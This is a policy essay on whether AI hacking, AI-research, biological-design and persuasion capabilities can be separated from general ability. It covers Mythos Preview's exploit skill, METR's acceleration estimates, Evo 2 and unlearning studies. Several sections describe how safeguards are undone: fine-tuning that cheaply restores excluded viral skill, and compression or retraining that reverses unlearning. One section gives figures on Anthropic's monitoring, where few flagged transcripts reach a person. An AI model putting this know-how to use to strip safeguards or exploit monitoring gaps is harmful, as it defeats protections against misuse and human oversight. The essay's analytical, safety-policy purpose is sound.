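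### Where Mythos Preview's skill came from

It is harder to settle whether hacking skill appears without special training, because the best evidence comes from the companies that do the training. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) said that the company had not explicitly trained the model to find and exploit flaws, and described the skill as "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy".

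Hacking ability rose abruptly from one model to the next. Opus 4.6 found flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs web-page code, but in several hundred attempts it turned them into working exploits (programs that use a flaw to take control) only twice. Mythos Preview did so 181 times in the same experiment. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it in the evening to find a way into a program and had a complete exploit the next morning.

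Beren, an AI blogger, offers a different explanation in *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026). He suspects that the jump came mainly from explicit reinforcement learning, in which a developer has a model attempt tasks many times and adjusts it to favour whatever worked, rather than from a research breakthrough or a bigger initial training run. He has no inside evidence, and his explanation contradicts Anthropic's account if the tasks were hacking tasks. If they were ordinary programming tasks, both accounts could be true, because tracking down a memory error to fix it is good practice for exploiting one.

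The dispute over whether Mythos was "on trend" is little help here, because people use the phrase for different comparisons, none of which isolates hacking. Ball meant that the model was about on trend for its size and training compute. Zvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, discusses Anthropic's internal index of general ability, where successive models follow a clear line over time until Mythos rises above it. He finds this unsurprising because Mythos is larger than its predecessors. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, points to a graph by the technology writer Ramez Naam in which Mythos is not far off trend on a public index of general ability.

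Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measured hacking ability separately in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of them on building exploits, into one index. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead. Anthropic's own researchers, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, later called the improvement a "step-change" in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026). If Marcus is right about general ability, hacking ability improved more than general ability did, which gives Beren's suspicion some support.

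A modest general improvement could also produce a jump of that kind in hacking, because an attack is a chain of steps and small gains on each step multiply. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and one failure ends it. A model that completes each step 90 percent of the time will finish the whole attack about 3 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step it will finish 19 percent of the time, and at 98 percent about half the time. Real attackers can retry a failed step, so this example exaggerates the effect.

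Specialised models are hard to use as a test because outsiders may not know how they differ from ordinary ones. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reported that OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Cyber in a limited preview for security professionals. A company can make a cyber version by training for extra skill or by having the model refuse less. The only way to tell which is to compare it with the ordinary model, with refusals switched off in both. The later version of Mythos Preview has the same problem. It improved between AISI's two rounds of testing, but outsiders don't know whether that came from security training or from more training of every kind.

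If Beren is right, a custodian could delay hacking capabilities by forbidding developers to train models on attacks. If all of Mythos Preview's lead on Epoch's index came from such training, the ban would have delayed that level by about seven months, when the trend would have reached it anyway. The delay would be longer if the trend itself depended on security training, which nobody outside the companies can rule out. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), Anthropic had expected other companies to need 6 to 18 months to match Mythos, but GPT-5.5 came close within weeks. This could have happened because general models had reached that point or because both companies had started training for it, so rivals' progress doesn't show whether the trend depends on security training.

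Anthropic's account looks more likely, because it fits how closely hacking skill has matched general software skill over several years. But no outsider has inspected the training it describes. A custodian with a right to inspect training records could check the account with little effort.

### What a model would lose without hacking

Carlini and colleagues say that the same improvements made Mythos Preview better at both exploiting and patching flaws. Experiments that remove hacking knowledge from a model test this link directly, but records of ordinary use already suggest where removing that knowledge would do harm.

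Finding a software flaw and exploiting it are different tasks, and for a while Anthropic had a model that was good only at the first. Opus 4.6 could hardly ever write a working exploit, but the 112 bug reports that Anthropic used it to send to Firefox's makers were all genuine, after screening that was partly done by a tool that automatically detects memory errors. A security company cited by Epoch AI says smaller models can also recognise some of the flaws that Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. Listing "builds working exploits" as a dangerous capability is therefore narrower than listing "finds software flaws", and would leave defenders much of what they use.

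Security teams would still have to do more of the checking themselves if a model couldn't write exploits. Teams that used Mythos Preview reported few false alarms, and Epoch AI attributes this partly to its skill at writing exploits, since a successful attack proves that a flaw is real. The benefit was less clear in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw there and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it beat earlier tools.

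The example of Opus 4.6 also doesn't show that a developer can keep a model good at finding flaws but bad at exploiting them. The model hadn't yet acquired the ability to write exploits; nobody had removed it. The next large general improvement supplied that ability. Keeping a model at that earlier stage might be possible, but the developer would have to stop one skill from improving while the skills around it improved.

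For hacking, the evidence supports notice and inspection of every new frontier model, with tests of its ability to build exploits, but it gives much less reason for custody.

### How much AI research AI now does

The models that broke into Zero Energy proposed explanations, ran experiments and fixed their tools, much as research engineers do. Automated AI research draws on the same skills. Measurements of it are newer than those of hacking, and most come from the companies that sell the models.

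Anthropic's figure is the most detailed. Campbell (2026) reported in September, in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, that the company says Claude leads about a quarter of its research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. "Leads" is the second-highest grade on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. It means that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. No work reached full autonomy, but more than 90 percent reached at least the grade below "leads", where people and Claude collaborate.

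IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology report, explains how Anthropic arrived at this. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from July 2026 work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree with 378 categories at the finest level. Claude then studied how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the grade. Anthropic therefore chose the data, and its own product graded it. The index also measures only who did the work, not the quality of the work.

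OpenAI made a comparable claim the same month in *Research acceleration* (2026), reporting that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), Naam is unconvinced that this amounts to acceleration and reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

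AI agents did less well when outside researchers tested them on whole projects. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few for a success rate, but they suggest that agents are better at engineering than at judging what is worth finding and whether they have found it. Public tests also show this strength in engineering. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems reproduced about 20 percent of the published results in one test in 2024 and nearly all of them fifteen months later, though that test supplies the original code and data.

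In May, METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR considered weak, partly because of its size and framing and partly because people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. METR's more important objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before it could do the research alone.

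By November METR had evidence that this was happening. It spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic with access to internal data and staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup, and attributed most of the speedup, as of October 2026, to AI. Human researchers were still in charge and used the models mainly as assistants.

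METR made the estimate, but it used scores from Anthropic's own index of general ability. In informal polls, staff who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR had warned about this kind of answer in May, and the figure is far above the measured change in pace. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who accepts that the company's heavy redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. He says publishing what drives the speedup would give rivals a roadmap.

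### Why custody would reach everyday coding

Skill at AI research probably rises with general ability, but the evidence is weaker than for hacking. Most of it tracks one company's models over time, and any two things that grow over the same months will appear correlated. Companies can get most of the skill without training for research separately, because they already train their models to write code, read technical documents and run programs for paying customers. However, OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and training directed at that goal could add research skill that a mandate might regulate separately.

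The clearest argument against separating out AI research is that a model denied this capability would also be less useful for harmless work. Two engineers might ask a model why a training job keeps running out of memory, one at a hospital training a program to read X-rays and the other at a frontier company training its next general model. The error, the code and the right answer may be identical. A model that could not help the second engineer could not help the first either, unless it could tell who was asking and why.

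Custody would extend to every model that can do automated AI research, which includes all good coding models if being able to fix the training job counts. Limiting custody to the frontier companies' own use of such models would exempt the hospital, but the custodian would then run the tools those companies use for most of their daily work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives one measure of that use, again based on Anthropic's own figure. More than 90 percent of Anthropic's research and development is at the level of collaboration or above, so little of it would remain outside the custodian's control.

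Controls on release wouldn't cover this use. In a risk assessment, Anthropic said it used Mythos Preview heavily inside the company for coding and generating data while only selected customers had access to it. The acceleration that METR measured also came from unreleased models. To control this item on the list, a custodian has to examine how the laboratory uses its models internally.

### Controlling the scale of use

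One reply is that the custodian could control how much AI research a company automates, regardless of which models can do it. An engineer could still ask for help with memory errors, but a company would need permission to have ten thousand agents run experiments on its next model. This would bring back the quantity test that works for chlorine, because the computing power needed to run thousands of copies of a model and then train a successor is scarce and expensive.

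A limit on scale wouldn't work for hacking, where a single use can do the damage. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run against Zero Energy cost $168, according to Help Net Security. Building a frontier model costs far more, so a limit on scale would at least restrict something relevant to AI research.

Companies also already measure scale, and an inspector could start from their records. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring system checked more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026 and blocked about one in every 47,000. A second system flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and a person reviews about 50 of them. Anthropic also measured how it divided its computing power between AI development and safety research during one week in July.

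The harder problem is deciding what to limit. A cap on training compute would have missed the recent acceleration, if METR is right that faster growth in compute didn't cause it. A cap on fully autonomous research would have missed it too, since people were still directing the work. To slow what METR observed, a custodian would have to limit the help that human engineers get from AI, which again means limiting everyday coding. A limit on autonomous work could matter later, because METR sees signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger part.

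Amodei's proposed waiting period for using new models in AI research would apply to the whole model for a fixed time, so no one would have to sort tasks into permitted and forbidden kinds. An inspector could check compliance from access logs. But until the wait ended, the company's engineers also couldn't use their best tool to fix ordinary bugs in the systems that build its models.

A custodian could instead require a person to approve every change to the code that trains a frontier model. The Next Web reports that human review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic because Claude writes code faster than people can check it. Requiring that review by law would limit the pace of development without taking any model away from its developer. But tired reviewers approve code they haven't read, and one in 2,000 flagged transcripts now reaches a person, so it would be tempting to let another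 model do the reading.

Any of these limits would be narrower than custody, because it would apply only to the few companies able to train a frontier model and would let them keep their models. It would also need inspectors with a legal right to see internal records, because METR's access depended on Anthropic's invitation and the company decided what the public could read. Changing one word could widen the limit. By Anthropic's count, a rule for research that AI "leads" would have covered 26 percent of the company's work in August 2026, and changing "leads" to "collaborates" would have raised that to more than 90 percent.

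## Testing whether biological design and persuasion can be separated

Compared with hacking and AI research, biological design and persuasion may depend less on general skill and more on the data a developer uses or how it tunes the finished model. If so, a law could separate them from the rest of AI more easily. The three questions used for hacking and AI research can test this.

In biology, the answers depend on the kind of model. A chatbot learns from text, including textbooks and laboratory manuals, and advises the person doing the lab work. A specialised biological model learns from DNA or protein sequences. It can predict what a mutation will do to a protein or write a new stretch of DNA, but it can't tell a beginner how to keep cells alive.

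### Beginners in a laboratory

Frontier chatbots outperform experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots also help beginners do real laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the web alone. The other 77 could also use the leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with no safety classifiers running.

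Together, the five tasks resembled making a virus from its known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus of the kind that gene therapists work with. Participants had to find the methods and choose the materials themselves. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with chatbots completed all three (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent).

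So few people finished that the trial leaves a wide range of possible effects. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the web-only group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. The chatbot group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. In an analysis they hadn't planned, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that chatbots made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with chatbots also tended to get further before they stalled, and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

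The chatbots were least reliable on specific details, and often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which makes sense for hands-on work that people learn by watching.

The clearest benefit was in growing cells, where 69 percent of the chatbot group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the web-only group. The difference was statistically significant among people who attended nearly every session. But growing cells is routine in biology, and a chatbot that refused to help with it would be little use to an ordinary student. The help with the clearest measured benefit is therefore also the hardest to separate from harmless teaching. A narrow entry on the list would have to cover the later, more specific steps instead.

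The trial is also weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Newer models may well make fewer mistakes with sequences and reagents, though they can't do much to fix a beginner's poor pipetting. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the last session, and AISI's estimates for hacking show how much a capability can grow in that time. A custodian that required a trial like this before each release would always be judging an old model.

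The trial doesn't rule out a 2.6-fold benefit, so it could not have reassured the developers that added safeguards in 2025 as a precaution. Decisions under a licensing rule would therefore depend on who has to prove what. If a developer must show that its chatbot gives beginners no meaningful help, even a trial of 153 people may not be enough to get a licence.

### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

Evo 2 is a model that predicts the next letter of a DNA sequence, much as a chatbot predicts the next token of text. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained it on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from bacteria, plants, animals and other organisms (*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*). They published all 40 billion of its parameters, along with the code and the training data.

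The model can design viruses that work. In its project update *Evo 2*, Arc Institute describes whole viruses that its team designed with the model after training it further on related viruses. They infect only bacteria and might one day treat antibiotic-resistant infections. Of the 285 designs the team tested, 16 reproduced and inhibited the bacteria they were meant to attack.

The same skill could be dangerous if applied to human viruses. Evo 2's developers therefore excluded from its training data the genomes of all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi. Their own tests suggested that this worked. Evo 2's predictions about mutations in human viral proteins did not correlate with laboratory measurements, and the human viral proteins it generated were effectively random. But Brixi and colleagues warned that someone might get around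 the exclusion by training the model further.

Two groups soon tried to restore the missing capability by fine-tuning Evo 2. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned it on harmful human viruses, which brought back part of the capability, according to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, used a smaller version of Evo 2 and found that the results depended on how closely the viruses were related. When they fine-tuned the model on a virus's close relatives, it quickly handled the virus itself about as well as familiar DNA. Fine-tuning on other genera, with the virus's whole genus (the grouping above species) held back, helped modestly in one test and not significantly in another.

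Wei and colleagues also compared the model's predictions about mutations with laboratory results. Fine-tuning raised the average correlation from 0.03 to 0.16, which is still weak but close to the score of an older protein model whose training data included the viruses.

These experiments show that fine-tuning improves Evo 2's handling of viruses, but not how much the exclusion had weakened it, because nobody has trained an Evo 2 with the viruses included to compare it with. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with their own protein models in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, training versions with and without viral proteins at five sizes. They measured how much each version improved from the smallest size to the largest. The models trained without viral proteins improved only 36 percent as much as the unfiltered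 ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, and 99 percent as much on other proteins.

These results show far better separation than the evidence on hacking does. Skill with viral proteins grew with model size mainly when the training data included viruses, and leaving that data out did little harm to performance on the rest of biology. But one family of viruses accounted for most of the loss in viral skill, and the exclusion made almost no difference for some other families. Maiwald and colleagues also caution that their tests measure how well a model handles viral proteins, and that nobody yet has a way to convert such scores into a risk of harm.

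The exclusion was also cheap to undo. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored average performance even in the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, for less than $80 of computing time. The computing cost rose with model size and might become an obstacle for a much larger model. It doesn't include the cost of finding the data, but most of the relevant sequences are public.

GovAI notes that this kind of fine-tuning has historically taken time and expertise, which has been a further obstacle. A general coding model can increasingly supply the expertise, because fine-tuning a small biological model is a modest piece of AI research. So even if a developer can keep skill with viruses out of a specialised model, progress in general models makes it easier for someone else to add it.

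### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran the largest experiments on what makes AI persuasive. They had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models, covering 707 issues in all. Each person rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model instructed to argue for a particular position, and rated the statement again. The persuasive effect is the difference in average final rating between these people and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

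The experiments compared several ways of making a model more persuasive:

| Change | Extra effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much training compute | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one of similar size | 3.5 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several draft replies, with open-weight models | 2.3 |
| Fine-tuning open-weight models on persuasive conversations | 0.3 (not significant) |
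| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Tailoring the argument to the individual | 0.4 |

Larger models were clearly more persuasive when all had the same tuning, but size was a poor guide to how persuasive the companies' own finished models were. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok-3, although those two models had used an estimated 5 and 12 times as much training compute. OpenAI's later tuning of GPT-4o evidently made it more persuasive. Outsiders don't know what that tuning consisted of or whether OpenAI intended this result, much as they don't know what gave Mythos Preview its skill at exploits.

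To choose among drafts, Hackenburg and colleagues first trained a separate model, a selector, to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot then wrote at least a dozen drafts at each turn, and the selector picked one to send. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The same method added only about 0.6 points to the effect of the companies' own models.

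The results on the first two questions are mixed. Persuasion rises with general ability, but tuning can matter more. Ordinary commercial models can also persuade people without further training by anyone outside the company, since they only need an instruction to do so. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed 36 to 42 percent of the original shift in their views.

### Debaters, canvassers and the speed of a reply

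Those experiments compared models with one another, while *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with people. In the first of its four experiments, the human persuaders were ordinary people, the best performers from an online persuasion tournament, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

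AI was more persuasive than every group. It beat ordinary people by 8.2 points, the tournament's best by 5.6 and the debaters by 4.6. In the last experiment, it was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children.

The researchers then looked for conditions under which people could match the AI. Forty-three of the debaters returned to spend about eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They still trailed it by 4.1 points. The AI had been writing 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

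The AI's advantage in these conversations therefore came mostly from how much information it could deliver. The 2025 experiments also suggest that information matters. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and instructions to use facts worked better than instructions to tell stories or appeal to moral values.

A custodian could in theory apply this finding by limiting how fast and how much a chatbot writes, without knowing anything about the model's training. But someone asking how a pension works would also have to wait a minute and a half for fifty words. The slowed AI could also still do harm, since it matched some of the best debaters in the world and a campaign could run thousands of copies at once.

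### Persuasion and ordinary explanation

Suppose a voter asks a chatbot whether her city should charge drivers to enter the centre. It replies with figures on traffic, air quality and shop takings from cities that have tried it. If she ends up in favour, the chatbot has persuaded her, and it may also have given her a good explanation. An examiner who measured only the change in her opinion couldn't tell whether the explanation was good, and would give a high persuasion score to any model that explains things well.

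This bears on the third question, whether a model would lose other skills without the capability. Neither set of experiments tried to remove persuasion from a model, so neither measured this directly. But if the skill consists largely of finding relevant facts and presenting them quickly, a model without it would be worse at teaching and at helping with research. On this evidence, persuasion looks harder to separate from other skills than viral design does.

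A rule against false claims may be worth having for its own sake, but a campaign that obeyed it could still be very persuasive. In the 2025 study, the instruction to use facts made the newer GPT-4o less truthful. Fact-checking rated 62 percent of its claims as accurate, against 78 percent under other instructions. But false claims don't seem to persuade people more than true ones. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all the experiments, they found that persuasion rose with the number of claims, with no sign that false ones had any extra effect.

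The main difference between a campaign and a teacher is that someone has chosen the campaign's conclusion before the conversation starts. In the experiments, the researchers wrote that choice into the model's instructions. A custodian could inspect such instructions, or ask who paid for a campaign and whether voters knew they were talking to a machine. These checks would regulate how people use a model, as the chemical weapons treaty regulates how people use chlorine, and would need no special authority over training.

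The drafter would still have to specify which campaigns are unlawful, since charities and health departments also choose their conclusions in advance. That question is more about politics and advertising than about AI. Changes to the wording also need watching. If an entry began as "covert political campaigns" and became "systems that can influence opinion", it would cover every chatbot that answers questions about public affairs.

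### Models too small for a compute threshold

A mandate that applies above a compute threshold could miss both a dangerous biological model and a small persuasive one. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per training token. For Evo 2, this gives 6 × 40 billion × 9.3 trillion, or about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The figure is approximate because Evo 2's internal design differs from that of most language models. The table uses the same method for the two other biological models and published figures for the chatbots.

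| Model | Works with | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest protein model of Maiwald and colleagues | Proteins | 6 × 10²¹ |
| Evo 2, smaller version | DNA | 1 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Text | 7 × 10²³ |
| Evo 2, full version | DNA | 2 × 10²⁴ |
| GPT-4o (outside estimate) | Text | 4 × 10²⁵ |

Anthropic's proposed threshold of 10²⁵ would include only GPT-4o. The 10²⁴ limit suggested by Hausenloy and colleagues would add the full version of Evo 2, but not the smaller version that Wei and colleagues fine-tuned. A custodian could therefore control every frontier chatbot but have no authority over a model that designs viruses.

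Lowering the threshold would be a poor remedy. To include the protein model, a custodian would have to set the threshold so low that it also covered every chatbot in the 2025 persuasion experiments, down to one with half a billion parameters. The mandate would then extend to most language models in order to reach a capability that is fairly easy to separate from them. Even the lower threshold would miss the fine-tuning, because Maiwald and colleagues restored the viral skill with less than half a percent of the computation used in the original training.

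Llama 3.1 8B, the small persuader, falls below both thresholds. According to the 2025 study, people with little computing power could turn such models into strong persuaders. But the selector in those experiments was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had fine-tuned through OpenAI's service on some 56,000 persuasive conversations. Fine-tuning the open-weight models had no significant effect. The small model's extra persuasiveness therefore came from a large one, and a custodian with a right to inspect OpenAI's service might have noticed the fine-tuning job.

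That opportunity probably won't last. Llama 3.1 405B took about as much compute to train as GPT-4o, and anyone can download it and try it as a selector. Instructing a model to use facts adds roughly as much persuasion as the selector does and requires no training. Toner and Fist list disinformation among the harms that don't come mainly from the most advanced systems and that frontier rules would neglect. A drafter has good reason to leave persuasion off the list, as OpenAI did, and to address persuasion campaigns through other laws.

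Biological design belongs on the list, but it probably needs two entries. Chatbots would be inspected and tested for how much they help a beginner. Specialised models would need a separate entry that doesn't mention compute, which fits Toner and Fist's doubt that one regulatory structure can handle both narrow models and the general frontier. That entry could name the training data, for example "any model trained on the genomes of viruses that infect people". An inspector could check this against a developer's files, and the entry wouldn't cover models trained on other data.

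Vaccine researchers would then need a licence for some of their models, and the rule would do little to stop people fine-tuning in private. It would also come late for models already in circulation. People have downloaded the Evo 2 models more than 100,000 times from a single website, according to Arc Institute.

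## Removing dangerous knowledge from a model

Evo 2's developers kept the genomes of human viruses out of its training data, but other researchers then restored part of the missing skill. A chatbot developer can also try data filtering, which means leaving dangerous text out of the training data. Or it can train the model on all the text and then use unlearning, which changes the model's parameters to remove the dangerous knowledge.

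If either procedure works, it undermines the third premise of the argument for collapse, that nobody can easily remove a dangerous capability. This matters most for open-weight models, because any user can switch off their other safeguards. If the knowledge were really missing, a custodian could release the model to everyone.

### Unlearning after training

Researchers usually test unlearning with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions that Li, Pan and colleagues wrote with specialists in biology, hacking and chemistry (*The WMDP Benchmark*, 2024). The 3,668 published questions cover knowledge close to the dangerous kind, so that the test itself doesn't teach anyone to build a weapon. To check that this works as a substitute, Li and colleagues held back 122 biology questions they considered too sensitive to publish. Both before and after unlearning,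 each of two models scored about the same on these questions as on the public ones.

The same team introduced Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a method that needs two collections of text. The "forget" set covers the knowledge the model should lose and consists of biology papers and, for hacking, passages from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The "retain" set contains ordinary Wikipedia text.

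As a model reads, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, its activations, and passes them to the next layer. RMU picks one layer and trains the model to lower this total:

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The forget loss is the squared distance between the model's activations at one layer on forget text and a fixed random target, averaged over the tokens. Lowering it fills that layer with noise when the text is about, say, modifying viruses, and the later layers can't use the noise. The retain loss is the squared distance between the model's activations on ordinary text and those of the original model. α sets the weight of the retain loss.

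Suppose a layer had only two activations. On a sentence about toxins they are (3, 1), and the random target is (6, 8), so the forget loss is 3² + 7² = 58. A change to the parameters would cut this to 40 but also shift the activations on a sentence about football from (2, 5) to (2, 6), a retain loss of 1. If α is 20, the change raises the total loss from 58 to 40 + 20 × 1 = 60, so training tends to avoid it. If α is 10, the total falls to 40 + 10 × 1 = 50, and the model forgets more about toxins but also gets somewhat worse on football.

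Li and colleagues tried RMU on several open-weight models. The table shows the percentage of questions that two of them answered correctly before and after RMU. Random guessing scores 25 percent. The broad exam is MMLU, a standard test covering 57 subjects.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP hacking | Broad exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |

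Both models lost nearly all their measurable dangerous knowledge, while their average exam scores fell by only a point or two. The loss was larger in neighbouring subjects, where Zephyr-7B also lost its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. Li and colleagues did not try to remove chemistry knowledge, because they doubted that the benefit would justify the loss of general ability. For hacking and virology, they suggested giving the public the unlearned model and keeping the original for approved researchers and security professionals.

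### How the knowledge comes back

In 2024, removing dangerous knowledge from a model looked fairly secure. An automated attack extracted an answer from the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps, but after 2,500 steps it still got gibberish from the version trained to forget dangerous knowledge.

It proved much less secure against people who could change the parameters. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, review the later tests and conclude that fine-tuning and other attacks easily reverse all the existing techniques. They cite an experiment by Deeb and Roger in which supposedly forgotten facts returned after further training on entirely different facts. The model can't have relearned them from that material, so they must still have been in the parameters.

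Removed knowledge can return without an attack. To save memory, developers often compress a finished model by storing each parameter less precisely, commonly in 4 bits, which allow only 16 values. Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, cite earlier work in which compression reversed up to 83 percent of the forgetting. In their own tests on Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on the WMDP biology questions rose again by as much as 5 to 7 percentage points after compression.

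The cause is rounding. Ordinary unlearning spreads its changes over all 8 billion parameters, so each one moves by only about two millionths. The gap between neighbouring stored values is roughly 380 times as wide, so most parameters round to the same value they would have had without unlearning.

### Newer methods

Sondej and Yang think unlearning fails because it damages the wrong part of the model. When they changed a model to make it forget that Paris is the capital of France, the change weakened "the capital of Spain is Madrid" 84 percent as much as the fact about Paris. Most of the damage was to general representations that both facts use, such as the idea of a capital. Further training on other facts repairs those shared representations, which also restores the model's ability to recall the fact about Paris.

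Their method therefore finds the activation patterns that many texts have in common, subtracts them, and changes the model using only what remains. It stops when the model's error on ordinary text has risen by 0.1 percent. In their experiments, fine-tuning did not restore knowledge removed before that point, but it could usually restore knowledge removed later.

On Llama 3.1 8B, Sondej and Yang's method reduced dangerous knowledge by more than 30 times as much as the best competing method, measured after a fine-tuning attack, and did a thirtieth of the damage to general performance. The ratio is so high partly because the competing method had little lasting effect. Accuracy can't fall by more than 100 points, so that method's lasting reduction was at most about three points. In the attack, Sondej and Yang retrained the model on 80 percent of the deleted facts and tested it on the other 20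 percent, so the result doesn't cover an attacker who can retrain the model on everything it lost.

Sondej and Yang worked from 347 questions, and the computation took less than 3 seconds of one chip's time per fact. At that rate, a million facts would take about 830 hours, which would cost a frontier company almost nothing. Compiling the list would be the expensive part, because experts would have to write down in advance every fact that matters.

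Sadhu and colleagues designed their method, MANSU, to survive compression. It traces which part of the network produces the dangerous answers, changes only that part (about 3 percent of the parameters), and enlarges each change until rounding can't erase it. After compression, accuracy on the biology questions fell another 4 points instead of recovering. The broad exam score stayed within 3 points of the original. None of their 94 runs with other methods both removed a meaningful amount of knowledge and kept it removed after compression. But a loss of up to 3 points on the broad exam is probably much larger than the tiny disruption at which Sondej and Yang's results became reversible, so knowledge that stays removed after compression might still return under fine-tuning.

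Some knowledge has both harmful and harmless uses. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, paired harmless questions with harmful ones, such as how to check a security patch and how to attack the flaw it fixes. The method measures which activation patterns the harmless questions produce and allows only changes to the model that leave those patterns alone. With this method, Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from Alibaba, went from answering 22.5 percent of harmful requests to answering 3.9 percent, and it still answered all the harmless ones.

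But the model had lost very little of its hacking knowledge. Its accuracy on the WMDP hacking questions fell from 49.3 to 48.0 percent, so it could still recognise the right answers and had mostly become more likely to refuse, as Ronchetti acknowledges. IBM's Granite-4.2-3B did lose most of its measurable hacking knowledge, dropping from 38.4 to 28.1 percent, but its score on the broad exam also fell, from 52.4 to 32.3. General ability fell in every configuration where hacking knowledge fell substantially. These are one researcher's results on small models, but they are consistent with the close correlation between hacking and general ability across larger ones.

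Results also vary a good deal from model to model. In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) combined forgetting and retained ability in a single score. On it, RMU clearly improved Mistral-7B but did no better than leaving the model alone for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Their own revision of RMU scored best on three of the four models they tested and zero on Llama. A custodian therefore couldn't approve an unlearning method once and then accept every model a developer had used it on.

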